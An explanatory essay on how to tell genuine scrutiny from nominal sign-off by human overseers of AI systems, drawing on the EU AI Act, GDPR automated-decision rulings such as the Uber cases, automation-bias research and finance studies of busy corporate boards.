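# How to tell genuine scrutiny from nominal participation among human overseers of AI systems

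## Who oversees AI systems and why their attention is in question

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system, or the company that develops it, and to step in when something is wrong. Radiologists in hospitals review the findings of image-reading software. Programmers approve or refuse the commands that a coding assistant proposes to run on their computers. Boards and committees decide whether an organisation may use a system, or whether a developer may release one. An organisation with overseers like these can point to a person who had the power to say no.

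An overseer of an AI system can hold the role, attend and sign without examining anything. This nominal participation can produce the same record as genuine scrutiny, in which the overseer would have decided differently if what they reviewed had been bad. OpenAI, for example, pays contractors to use their own judgment in reading users' prompts and grading its models' answers. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report by the news site 404 Media that several of these contractors lost their jobs for having an AI do the work.

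### What human oversight consists of

Laws and company policies often call for human oversight without specifying what it involves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, overseers are deliberately assigned to the role and trained for it, so a bystander who happens to notice a mistake does not count. Oversight is usually distributed over several people and levels of an organisation. Overseers monitor the system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. They intervene in response to what they see by correcting an output, halting a process, passing the case upwards or having the system retrained.

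On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe, so an overseer's presence alone does not count. But harm is often rare, arrives late and has many causes, which makes it weak evidence about any one overseer. Scrutiny itself cannot be observed directly, so anyone judging whether a particular person is doing the job has to rely on indicators, which are observable signs of it.

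The available indicators depend on how many decisions an overseer makes. A case reviewer approves or rejects single outputs or actions, often many in a day, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A review body decides a few large questions, as when a hospital's radiology governance committee restricts an AI tool to certain groups of patients. Both examples come from Gaube and colleagues, who sort oversight by layer (real-time, systemic and compliance) and note that one person can fill several roles. For measurement, the number of decisions matters more than the layer, because hundreds of small decisions yield statistics, while three or four large ones yield little beyond minutes and attendance lists.

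### What the EU's AI Act requires

European Union law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers.

Article 14 of the Act binds providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must supply the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with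 the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role.

Neither article contains a test of whether an overseer who has all this examines anything. The closest is Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), under which nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule.

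At the end of 2026, neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses they cover, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were running late. The calendar below follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and, for the transparency duties, the law firm DLA Piper's guide for employers, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*.

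| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring; support for staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
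| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The literacy duty, which already applies, became weaker in July 2026. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

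For review bodies, the closest European text is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer that signs must decide who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The developer must then give those people staff, money, information and computing power, under the supervision of its management bodies. Like Articles 14 and 26, this commitment covers who holds a role and what means they have to carry it out.

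Critics doubt that the oversight articles, once they apply, will make overseers much more attentive. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, criticizes the Act for placing the awareness duty on providers, which leaves design and working context poorly covered as causes of automation bias. It also describes the duty as hard to enforce. McClune makes the more basic complaint that nobody has said who the overseer should be, and that in many companies the role goes to an existing employee.

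### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is older than the current generation of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the concept to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that people in aviation and similar monitoring work both overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. To measure the effect, researchers can record a person's own judgment, then show them a faulty machine suggestion, and count how often a correct judgment becomes incorrect. This excludes mistakes the person would have made without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* takes this method from an earlier review of the field.

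The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort matters for overseers because in most workplaces approving takes one click and objecting takes an explanation. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Some experiments found that people in a hurry relied more on the machine, while others found that they relied on it less.

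Approval fatigue is the decline in care that comes with repeated requests for approval, and it can affect even overseers who don't greatly trust the system. Claude Code, the coding assistant of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic justified letting software make most of these decisions by saying that this was safer than the way a typical user handles the prompts. Anthropic sells the product, but it was also conceding that its earlier safeguard, user approval, had not worked well.

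The volume of requests is only part of the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and the files they handle, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The prompt does not show that code, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped much.

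*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving rather than from growing confidence in the system. Gaube and colleagues point out that employers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and with long stretches of passive watching, for which people are poorly suited.

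### Base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate

An approval rate of 93% means little unless one knows how many commands deserved rejection. It would be alarming if a third of all commands were dangerous, but not if one in a thousand were. Psychologists normally handle this problem with signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks where an observer has to pick out a signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as such a task.

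Suppose a case reviewer receives 1,000 items in a month and 50 of them are faulty. The base rate, the share of items that are faulty, is 5%. The reviewer rejects 40 of the 50 faulty items, a hit rate of 80%, and 20 of the 950 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. A colleague reads nothing and rejects 60 items at random to look busy. On average, 3 of these will be faulty and 57 sound, so the colleague's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 6%.

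Each of the two has approved 940 items out of 1,000. Their approval rates are identical, and only the distance between hit rate and false-alarm rate tells them apart. To calculate that distance, though, someone has to know which 50 items were faulty, and in ordinary work nobody does. (Engineers often report the same quantities under other names. The false-negative rate is the share of faulty items that get through, here 20% for the first reviewer, and the false-positive rate is the false-alarm rate.)

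A review committee that rules on four model releases a year would need decades to make enough decisions to estimate its hit rate, and its members would have changed several times by then.

### Why company boards are a useful comparison

Finance researchers have studied one long-standing kind of part-time oversight committee at length, the company board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and answers to the shareholders. Some directors are also company executives. Outside directors, who are not, usually have a main job elsewhere or have retired from one, and attend a limited number of meetings a year. Boards pass much of their detailed work to small committees of directors with fixed tasks, such as the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and deals with the external auditor. Finance researchers call the board's work of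 checking management "monitoring", as distinct from advising it.

Outside directors depend on the people they oversee. Most of what they know about the company comes from papers its managers prepare, the company pays their fees, and the chief executive can often influence who joins the board. The outsiders on an AI developer's safety committee, such as the one OpenAI's board set up in 2024, are in much the same position.

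Boards also leave records. A company with shares on an American stock exchange must send its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting. The statement lists the directors standing for election, the other boards they sit on and their committees. It also gives the number of board meetings and names directors who missed too many of them. Company failures are recorded too, in corrected accounts, fraud cases, lawsuits and bankruptcies. Researchers can therefore study thousands of companies over several decades to see whether those with overstretched or absent directors later got into more trouble. AI oversight is too new to have records going back that far.

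The comparison with corporate boards is limited because directors serve the shareholders. Finance studies therefore judge boards by measures such as share returns, executive pay and the quality of the accounts. A board that lets a risky but profitable product through may have served its shareholders well while people outside the company bear the damage, so a sign that predicts good returns does not necessarily predict fewer harms.

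Directors also rarely judge technical safety. They usually deal with accounts, acquisitions and pay, where auditors and long-settled standards can guide them. A director who has to judge whether a new AI model could help someone build a weapon may read every page of the file and still lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. The boards of aircraft makers and drug companies face more similar questions, but those companies are a small part of the finance data.

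## What makes scrutiny genuine

Genuine scrutiny has two parts: the overseer examines the matter, and the decision depends on what the examination finds. A director who reads the whole file on a new AI model and misses the danger in it has done more than attend and sign, but has protected nobody. The counterfactual test for the second part is whether the overseer would have objected if the item had been faulty. The objection must be able to change the decision, as a rejection or a vote can, so a complaint that everyone is free to ignore does not count.

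Suppose a bank has a program that proposes which loan applications to refuse, and an employee who reviews each refusal before it goes out. The bank also has a simple filter that blocks every refusal where the applicant's income is missing from the file. The filter passes the counterfactual test every time for that one fault, but it examines nothing else, so it would miss a refusal based on another customer's debts. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that one hope behind human oversight is that people may judge single or unusual cases better than a machine does. Nobody can write a rule for a fault they didn't foresee, so an overseer who works like a filter adds little to the software.

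A new employee at the same bank might read every page of the file and check the sums, but this attention won't help the applicant if the employee approves the refusal without knowing that the bank's rules count income from a second job.

The counterfactual test is hard to apply to a single item. The item is either faulty or sound, so an evaluator has to infer what the overseer would have done in the other case from how they handle other items. The result also depends on the kind of fault, since a reviewer who always notices a wrong name may never notice unfair treatment. Someone who rejects everything passes the test, so the evaluator also has to ask whether the overseer would have approved the item if it had been sound. Over many items, the evaluator can answer both questions by measuring how often the overseer rejects faulty items (the hit rate) and how often they reject sound ones (the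 false-alarm rate).

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, identified four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the problem. Someone who can only watch lacks causal power, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that everyone in the workplace ignores. An option still counts if it is unattractive, for example because using it would halt a whole production line.

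*Epistemic access* means knowing well enough what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The knowledge need not be perfect, but it sometimes has to include social or cultural norms, because an overseer who doesn't know them could not recognise certain risks.

An overseer has *self-control* if they can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can monotonous work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering.

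*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Overseers fail this condition when they lack motivation, have a conflict of interest or mean harm. For instance, a racist overseer might overrule an admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

The list omits competence because it is mostly knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. Sterz and colleagues also require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility, so on their account an overseer whose stop button does not work is neither effective nor to blame for the harm. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much a given job requires.

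Sterz and colleagues derived these four conditions by argument rather than from measurements of overseers. The conditions describe a person's position before any item arrives, and scrutiny is what the person then does with the item. But someone who meets all four will usually look at the item and act on what they find, so when scrutiny fails, it makes sense to ask which condition was missing.

### Four failures that look alike

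When a reviewer approves a faulty item, the record shows only the approval and the reviewer's name. The reviewer may have been inattentive, incompetent, powerless or dependent on the people they oversee. An investigator can often find out which by showing the reviewer the item again and asking what they made of it the first time.

| Failure | Missing condition | What a second look at the item reveals | Likely remedy |
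|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Self-control, or fitting intentions in someone who does not care | The overseer sees the fault at once | Fewer items, more varied work, rest |
| Incompetence | Epistemic access | The overseer still does not see the fault | Training, expertise in the field, clearer outputs |
| Powerlessness | Causal power | The overseer had seen the fault and objected, without effect | Authority and a working way to intervene |
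| Dependence | Fitting intentions | The overseer had seen the fault and kept quiet | Separate roles, independent appointment, protection from reprisals |

The method is far from perfect, since a dependent overseer has a strong reason to pretend not to have noticed. Still, it is worth trying before spending money on a remedy. Otherwise the money could be wasted on training a reviewer whose manager overrules every objection, or on a better stop button for one who cannot tell when to press it.

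Strictly speaking, only inattention is nominal participation. Overseers who fail in the other ways may have spent hours reading in good faith, so an employer who treats every failure as laziness will discipline the wrong people.

Overseers who cannot change anything may also gradually stop looking. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are findings about what people felt, so they do not prove that participants without a choice paid less attention.

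Hard work without the right support can wear people down as well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check each answer individually and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies such as learning where the system was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were about interface design, had few participants, and focused more on people's experiences than on how many errors they caught. Even so, they show how a diligent overseer could lose the motivation that fitting intentions depend on.

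Making overseers answer for their decisions may make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass to avoid justifying the override.

### Where the law draws the line

European courts and regulators have had to distinguish real from token human involvement because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reproduces the article's wording. An organisation can avoid the restriction by putting a person into the process, so the protection depends on what that person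 has to do.

Under joint guidelines from European data protection authorities, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision (quoted in lecture slides on the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog, 2022). Symbolic involvement is not enough. When someone asks for human intervention, the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", as the ICO quotes the guidelines. The relevant evidence is therefore what powers the reviewer had and whether they considered anything besides the machine's output.

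The Dutch data protection authority published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. That requirement covers what assessors examine, but to find out whether they would object to a bad result, an organisation would also have to look at what they do when the algorithm is wrong.

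Organisations may have to prove that human involvement was real. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, reported the same authority's concern that staff did not always intervene meaningfully after its selection software had selected a case, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that they did.

#### The Uber ruling

The best-known court case on the question concerns four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. Uber explained that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention (De Clercq, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*). According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court accepted Uber's explanation because the drivers had not contested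 it.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal came to a different conclusion for three of the four. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that Uber again described its two reviewers and the internal protocols under which they had to look at facts beyond the software's information. The court was not satisfied, because Uber had not explained how these people influenced the decisions. It also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than purely symbolic. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account for good.

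Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible.

An interview is good evidence that somebody examined the case, but weaker evidence that the decision depended on the examination. Uber closed that account too, and an interviewer can ask the questions with the outcome already decided. The missing figures would be better evidence of whether interviews affected decisions. If the team had cleared, say, a fifth of the drivers it interviewed, that would at least show that an interview sometimes changed the result. Without such figures, the requirement that two people agree is weak evidence too, because one of them may simply sign what the other has decided.

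In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million, partly over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these cases, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which had received the drivers' complaint. Uber objected that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). By October it had appealed, and no court had given a final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The fine is less informative than the 2023 ruling about how much a reviewer must do, because the authority found no human involvement at all.

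#### The British rules

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law moved from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

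The regulator's draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), spells out what "meaningful" requires. ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can have an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
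- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A human must review every decision about a person before the organisation applies it, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or merely typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

The British list covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions well, causal power and epistemic access. It contains little about the other two, self-control and fitting intentions, so a reviewer who is tired or fears the boss could still formally meet most of it. An earlier ICO view went somewhat further. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot demonstrate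 that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example does not specify what the review consisted of. A manager who only glanced at the flag would fit it nearly as well as one who asked the employee why they were late.

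*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override took place, but it may be unable to show what the clinician saw on the screen, what confidence level the system reported, or whether intervention was still possible. Without a record of these details, an investigator can hardly tell whether a reviewer had epistemic access or causal power at the time.

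The British guidance on AI and automated decisions is not yet final. The ICO still listed it as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Five test cases

A careful reviewer of a very good system may go a year without objecting to anything. The scrutiny is genuine if the reviewer reads each item and would have stopped a bad one, even though a colleague who never looked would leave an identical record. But it may not stay genuine, and the same reviewer may well miss an error months later that they would have caught at the start. Sterz and colleagues point out that people find it rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, and that a long period without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

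An expert who decides in two seconds can also be scrutinising genuinely. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a worker, and they count this as a real decision. An experienced radiologist may likewise recognise an obvious fracture almost instantly. The decision time has to be long enough to find the faults that could be present. Two seconds may be enough for the fracture, but not for a mismatch between the image and the patient's history, which the radiologist would have to open another document to find. Expertise doesn't guarantee that an overseer will catch faults, as physicians in one trial missed errors made by an AI system.

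Suppose an adviser reads every release file closely and sends objections to a manager who has no duty to answer them. The adviser examines the matter and would notice a fault, but no decision depends on what they notice, so they fall outside the definition. This is the organisation's failure rather than the adviser's, and calling the arrangement genuine scrutiny would credit the organisation with a safeguard it doesn't have. An outvoted committee member is in a better position, because their vote counts and a few more like it would have changed the outcome.

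Disagreement does not prove that a reviewer is paying attention. A reviewer who rejects items at random to look busy is not scrutinizing them at all, because the rejections do not depend on anything in the items.

The committee member who defers to a trusted colleague is the hardest case. Suppose a committee of five must decide whether a hospital may use a diagnostic system. One member, a statistician, works through the validation data and recommends approval. The other four vote with the statistician without reading the data. If the data had been bad, the statistician would have objected and the others would have followed, so the committee's decision passes the counterfactual test. The committee as a whole has scrutinised the system, even though four of its members did not scrutinise it themselves.

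### Is deference a failure?

A reasonable objection to this verdict is that committees exist partly so that people can divide the work. A lawyer who insists on judging the validation data personally will probably do it badly, and may overrule the statistician for poor reasons. Trusting a competent colleague is often the most responsible choice. On this view, there is an important difference between the deferring lawyer and someone who signs unread papers, and it is a mistake to define them as the same.

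A member who defers can still examine the grounds for trusting the colleague. Without knowing any statistics, the lawyer can ask whether the statistician worked through the data or only read the supplier's summary, whether the question falls within the statistician's field, and whether the statistician has ties to the supplier. The counterfactual test then applies to the deference itself. If the lawyer would have objected had the statistician skipped the data or been working for the supplier, the lawyer's vote depends on an examination, though a different one from the statistician's. A member who would have voted the same way regardless is participating nominally, even if the colleague is trustworthy.

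This answers most of the objection, but five members who rely on one reading of the data provide only one check on the data, and the committee should not present their five signatures as five checks. If the lawyer also examined the contract or the consent forms, which the statistician ignored, the division of labour has added another check. If the other four members examined nothing else, their votes add only whatever checking they did of the statistician.

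It also matters whom an overseer defers to. A hospital appoints a reviewer to catch its AI system's mistakes, and a reviewer who relies on the system's own judgment removes that check, even if the system has a better record than the statistician. The same applies to a board member who defers to the chief executive on whether the chief executive's project is safe. In both cases the trust may be well founded, and it may even lead to the right result in most individual decisions, but it cannot reveal when the system or the chief executive is wrong.

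## Workload and other commitments

An overseer's capacity is the attention their other work leaves them for the matters before them. It limits how much attention they can give, but they may give far less. A retired engineer with one committee seat and no other commitments has plenty of capacity but may still not open any of the files. A chief executive who sits on four outside boards may study a few files closely but probably cannot study them all.

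Capacity is an attractive indicator because outsiders can often estimate it before anything goes wrong, for instance from the board seats listed in proxy statements. Investors have long treated a high number of seats as a warning sign. Many finance studies have tested whether it is one, with conflicting results.

### The argument from overcommitment

The case against directors with many seats runs roughly as follows:

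1. A director has a limited number of working hours.
2. Each board seat uses up some of them.
3. A director with fewer hours for a company monitors its managers less well.
4. So directors with many seats are, on average, weaker monitors.

One corporate directorship took an average of 228 hours in 2011, according to a National Association of Corporate Directors estimate cited in *Going Overboard?* (Cashman, Gillan and Jun, 2012). At that rate, three board seats take 684 hours, about a third of a normal working year. A retired person could manage this easily, but someone who already runs a company full-time might not.

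Board seats also differ in how much work they involve. A small company with one product needs less of a director's time than a fast-growing multinational. Cashman and colleagues tried workload measures that allowed for such differences, and found that they predicted company performance about as well as a simple count of seats, which is usually the only measure available to outsiders.

The step from fewer hours to weaker monitoring is easier to doubt. Directors may learn things on one board that help them reach sound judgments faster on another. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that directors with many seats are otherwise no better than directors with few. If companies compete for the most able people, those people will hold the most seats, and their ability may make up for the lost hours.

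### Busy boards at large companies

Fich and Shivdasani (2006) provide the best-known evidence for the argument in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, which covers 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called an outside director busy if he or she sat on three or more public company boards, and a board busy if at least half of its outside directors were. About a fifth of the boards met this definition.

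Fich and Shivdasani found that companies with busy boards had lower valuations. These companies' market-to-book ratio, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in the accounts, was about 0.04 lower. (The paper's conclusion describes this as 4.2% lower, which would be correct only if the typical ratio were close to 1.) Return on assets, a measure of profitability, was 0.24 percentage points lower, a difference Fich and Shivdasani call not particularly large.

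Their results on the dismissal of chief executives are more informative about scrutiny. A board that examines performance should be more likely to remove the chief executive when performance is bad than when it is good, so these results come close to a counterfactual test. When profitability fell by 50% relative to the industry, the probability that the board forced out the chief executive rose by 3.52 percentage points if the board was not busy, but by only 0.59 points if it was. Among boards with a majority of outside directors, the increases were 6.94 and 1.54 points.

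These estimates rest on only 58 forced departures, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Poor profits are also an imperfect sign that a chief executive should go, because they may result from bad luck.

Fich and Shivdasani also looked at how share prices moved when directors left, after subtracting the movement expected from the market as a whole. When busy directors left voluntarily, the company's shares rose by an average of 1.33% on the day of the news, compared with 0.9% for other directors. The rise was 2.2% in the 18 cases where the board was no longer busy after the departure, and 0.7% in the 27 cases where it remained busy. When an additional board seat made a director busy, shares in the companies where the director already served fell by about 1%.

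One of their examples is Elaine Chao, who sat on six boards when newspapers reported in December 2000 that she would join the US cabinet. Shares in all six companies rose, by an average of 3.8% more than expected over two days. But investors may have welcomed having a friend in government. Share prices reflect what investors believe about a director, and investors know little about what happens in boardrooms.

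### Evidence that busy directors do their share

By contrast, Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, had studied a larger sample of 3,190 American companies in 1995 and found no significant relation between the number of seats directors held and the company's market-to-book ratio two years later.

They also checked whether directors with three or more seats avoided committee work. In a random sample of 200 companies from the Forbes 500, a list of the largest American corporations, these directors served on 1.69 committees on average, compared with 1.39 for directors with one or two seats. Their committees held more meetings in total, 6.44 a year compared with 5.40, and they were more likely to chair one. The results were similar at 100 smaller companies, except that the difference in chairing was too small to be statistically reliable.

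This is good evidence that companies give busy directors more to do, but much weaker evidence that the directors do it well, because the figures come from company filings that list committees and count their meetings. A director who signs whatever the audit committee receives would count as much toward the average as one who checks the accounts. Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how much effort directors made.

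Ferris and colleagues also tested whether companies with busy directors face more claims of securities fraud, as they should if those directors fail to watch what managers tell investors. They identified 133 companies in their sample that faced such suits between 1996 and 1998, and found no relation between being sued and the number of board seats directors held. However, a lawsuit is only an allegation, and with so few sued companies the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

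### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a busy board. Ferris and colleagues mostly used averages, which one very busy person can distort. Fich and Shivdasani give the example of the casino company MGM Grand, whose three outside directors held eight, two and one seats in 1993. The average was 3.66, although only one director was busy. At Clorox, a maker of household products, the average was only 2.66, but three of the six outside directors were busy. When Fich and Shivdasani used averages in their own data, the relation between board busyness and valuation was no longer statistically significant.

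Cashman and colleagues found two further reasons in 11,494 yearly observations of American companies from 1999 to 2008. They measured valuation with Tobin's Q, calculated in the same way as Fich and Shivdasani's market-to-book ratio. In a simple comparison between companies, busy boards were associated with lower valuations at large companies in the S&P 500 share index but higher valuations at smaller companies. Fich and Shivdasani had studied only large companies, while Ferris and colleagues' sample consisted mostly of smaller ones.

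The positive relation among smaller companies disappeared when Cashman and colleagues added firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself in other years and so remove lasting differences between companies. For example, a company with a famous brand may have a high valuation every year and also find it easy to attract sought-after directors. In a simple comparison between companies, the brand's effect on valuation would look like the directors' effect.

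With this correction, the relation was negative in both groups. When a board became busy, Tobin's Q fell by an estimated 3.8% at S&P 500 companies and 5.3% at the others. These estimates were statistically significant only at a lenient threshold, but the relation was also negative when busyness was measured by the share of busy directors or the average number of seats.

Struggling companies might still recruit well-connected directors to rescue them, in which case low valuations would cause busy boards. Cashman and colleagues therefore related each year's valuation to how busy the board had been one, two and three years earlier, and got similar results. Fich and Shivdasani found that busy directors were more likely than others to leave after poor performance. Such departures would tend to hide a harmful effect of busy boards in the data.

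Summaries of the older research are not always reliable. Fich and Shivdasani cite a 1996 study by Beasley as evidence that accounting fraud is more likely when outside directors hold more seats, but Cashman and colleagues cite it as evidence that fraud is less likely.

### Separating attention from ability

Comparing a company with itself over time does not remove differences between directors. Ferris and colleagues found that directors whose companies had done well went on to hold more seats, which suggests that the market rewards ability or at least reputation. Stein and Zhao (2019) point out in *Independent executive directors* that the number of seats a director holds therefore reflects both ability and how much attention the director can spare. More recent studies avoid this problem by looking for events that suddenly take up directors' time without changing their ability.

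Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, explain the idea with two similar companies. A director of one also sits on the board of a carmaker, while a director of the other also sits on a board in a different industry. If the car industry becomes turbulent, the carmaker will need more of its director's time, and the first company will probably get less. Any difference that then appears between the two companies is likely to come from the loss of that director's attention.

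Renjie and Verwijmeren applied this to 2,264 American companies between 1996 and 2017, treating an industry as turbulent when its share prices were unusually volatile. Distracted directors were about 10% more likely to miss more than a quarter of a company's board meetings. This is a small absolute change, since only about 2% of directors missed that many in the first place. The effect on valuation was larger, with Tobin's Q 2.3% to 3.3% lower at an average level of distraction.

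Renjie and Verwijmeren found that distraction lowered valuations whether the other industry was doing well or badly. This suggests that the drop didn't come from direct business ties between the first company and that industry. If the company sold parts to carmakers, for example, trouble in the car industry might hurt it, but a boom should help it. The results also held when they excluded supplier and customer industries.

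Stein and Zhao studied outside directors who work as executives at another company, using data on 2,993 companies from 1996 to 2016. They counted such a director as distracted in years when the employer's shares were among the worst-performing fifth. For each distracted director on the board, return on assets was 0.35 percentage points lower and the chief executive's pay was 2% higher. Companies with distracted directors also had to correct their accounts for irregularities more often.

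The effect on dismissals was in the same direction as the one Fich and Shivdasani reported, but weaker. A fall in performance from fairly good to fairly poor made an undistracted board 95% more likely to force out the chief executive, and a board with one distracted director 73% more likely.

The two studies disagree about what managers do when directors are distracted. Renjie and Verwijmeren found that companies with distracted directors invested less and bought fewer other companies, but that their acquisitions were no worse than usual. The companies did not catch up once the distraction had passed, so Renjie and Verwijmeren concluded that managers were mostly putting in less effort. Stein and Zhao found that investors reacted less favourably to acquisitions by companies with distracted directors, which suggests that boards were approving weaker deals. An AI developer under pressure to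 release models quickly may be more likely to take risks than to reduce its effort, but neither study tested companies in that position.

Researchers have also studied deaths and mergers that changed directors' workloads. According to Renjie and Verwijmeren, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) used 220 sudden deaths of directors, which increased the workload of surviving colleagues who also sat on other boards, and Hauser (2018) used mergers that eliminated a board and so freed some of its directors from a commitment. Stein and Zhao write that these studies generally support the view that distraction is harmful.

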